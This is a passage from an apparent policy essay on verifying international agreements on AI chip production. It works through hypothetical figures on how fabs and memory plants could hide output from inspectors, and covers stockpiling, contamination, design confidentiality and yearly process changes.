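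Chipmakers once trusted an intermediary with similar data, supplying figures on their capacity and wafer starts to a programme called SICAS, which published only totals. Semiconductor Digest (2006) used its data to report that the world's fabs were running at 91.2 percent of capacity in the second quarter of that year. But participation was voluntary, and One River's *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012) reports that the American industry association stopped publishing the capacity report after significant changes in which companies took part. Jewell (2014), in *Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising*, wrote that nobody had produced reliable worldwide capacity figures since. An agreement would have to make participation compulsory.

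SICAS also had an easier job, because its users wanted to know about the market and had little reason to suspect companies of lying. An auditor of AI chips would have to guard against fraud. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that inspectors compare the chips at a site with reported counts and serial numbers, and warns that a company can stage an inspection. It cites the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged plot to smuggle chips to China. One of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. The paper recommends that inspectors get the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance and check them on arrival.

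The bigger problem is political, because governments would have to take the auditors' word that a rival's fab was complying. If the auditors reported a violation, the accused government would demand the evidence, which would include the yield. Having auditors keep secrets from the US or Chinese government would also conflict with the draft by Scher and colleagues.

An auditor still looks more practical than a sealed counter for a first agreement, because nobody has built such a counter for a fab. Auditors could start with one product and move some of the counting to sealed devices later. If governments started with sealed counters instead, they would have to wait for a machine that both sides might refuse to trust.

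### A memory plant

A plant that makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would present a different problem, because it could also use its wafers to make memory for ordinary computers. HBM chips need their own masks, with space for the vertical connections that join a stack, but they are made from the same blank wafers as ordinary memory and on mostly the same machines.

A hypothetical memory plant starts 100,000 wafers a month and declares 20,000 of them as HBM. Each wafer yields 500 good 3-gigabyte memory chips. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory, so it needs 64 of these chips. If the plant secretly moved another 5,000 wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, it would have 2.5 million extra chips, enough for about 39,000 accelerators if none failed during stacking. Its total wafer starts and electricity bill would stay the same.

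Counting wafer starts would therefore be nearly useless unless inspectors could also tell which product each wafer carried. They would do better to count at the line that thins the chips and bonds them into stacks, since ordinary memory rarely goes there.

But stacking creates another secret yield. If each of the eight layers in a stack bonds correctly 99 percent of the time, the share of good stacks is

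0.99⁸ ≈ 92%

The declared 20,000 wafers would supply chips for 1.25 million stacks. A plant with a stacking yield of 92 percent that claimed 80 percent could hide about 150,000 stacks a month, enough for 19,000 accelerators. Each stack also sits on a base chip, which for some newer products comes from a logic fab. Inspectors could compare deliveries of base chips with the number of stacks, though the difference would again show how many had failed.

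Memory might still be a better point of control than processors in some countries. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output of computing power could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as its domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent. A company that short of memory would have limited use for a large hidden stock of processors.

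Buyers can stockpile memory too if they know controls are coming. According to a SemiAnalysis estimate cited by Epoch AI, Samsung exported around 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before American restrictions took effect. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so the December shipments could have supplied about 1.75 million of these chips. An agreement that gave a year's notice of its first inspections would encourage the same stockpiling.

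### Clean rooms, customers' designs and yearly changes

#### Contamination

Because a speck of dust can ruin a chip, inspectors would have to wear the same suits as the staff and leave most of their equipment outside. They should not open a wafer carrier themselves, because a full one is worth about $440,000 at the $17,500 that Epoch AI uses as the typical price of a 5-nanometre wafer.

In the invented visit, the inspectors avoid most of this risk by letting the fab's own machines read the wafer numbers. They could watch from behind glass, but they would depend on the fab's equipment and would need a way to test it, perhaps with a few marked wafers of their own that had passed the fab's cleaning procedure.

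A dishonest manager could also use contamination as an excuse for missing chips. If the yield fell by one percentage point after a visit, the fab would lose 6,000 good chips that month. A manager who had secretly diverted 6,000 chips could therefore report such a fall and blame the inspectors. Yields vary anyway, so nobody could easily show whether the inspectors had caused the fall, or whether it had happened at all.

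#### Customers' designs

The fab holds its customers' most valuable files. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* notes that designers give the fab a detailed description of the chip's physical layout, which can take a year or more to produce. An inspector who compared a wafer with those files could be sure which product it was, but would see a design that belongs to Nvidia or AMD, not the fab.

The designer could run the layout file through a standard formula that produces a short code, or digital fingerprint, and register the code with the inspectorate. The fab would run the same formula on its copy. Matching codes would show that the files were identical without revealing anything about the design. However, the fab could still have made its masks from a different file, and even a harmless correction to the layout would change the code. Inspectors would still need to take a few finished chips apart,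 with the designer's consent.

#### New processes and products

A facility agreement for a fab would go out of date much faster than one for a chemical plant, which can stay useful for years. Glenn K. Lockwood, who keeps a public record of the Ascend line, reports that Huawei plans a new generation every year and has moved one version of its Ascend 960 forward by three quarters. The chemical rules allow 90 days to conclude a facility agreement, which is about a quarter of the year that such a chip would be Huawei's newest.

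Yields change even faster. Suppose the invented fab's yield was 60 percent at the last inspection and rose to 70 percent soon afterwards. Until the next check, the fab could make 60,000 more good chips a month than inspectors would estimate from the old yield. Inspectors would have to visit most often during the first months of a new process, which is also when yield data is most valuable to a rival.

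The mix of products would shift as well. TrendForce, a market-research firm, expected AI to take 36 percent of 3-nanometre capacity in 2026, up from 5 percent in 2025. A procedure written for a fab where one wafer in 20 carried AI chips would be out of date a year later. Memory per accelerator also changes, from 80 gigabytes in an H100 to 288 in a B300, so inspectors counting memory stacks would need a new conversion rate for almost every product.
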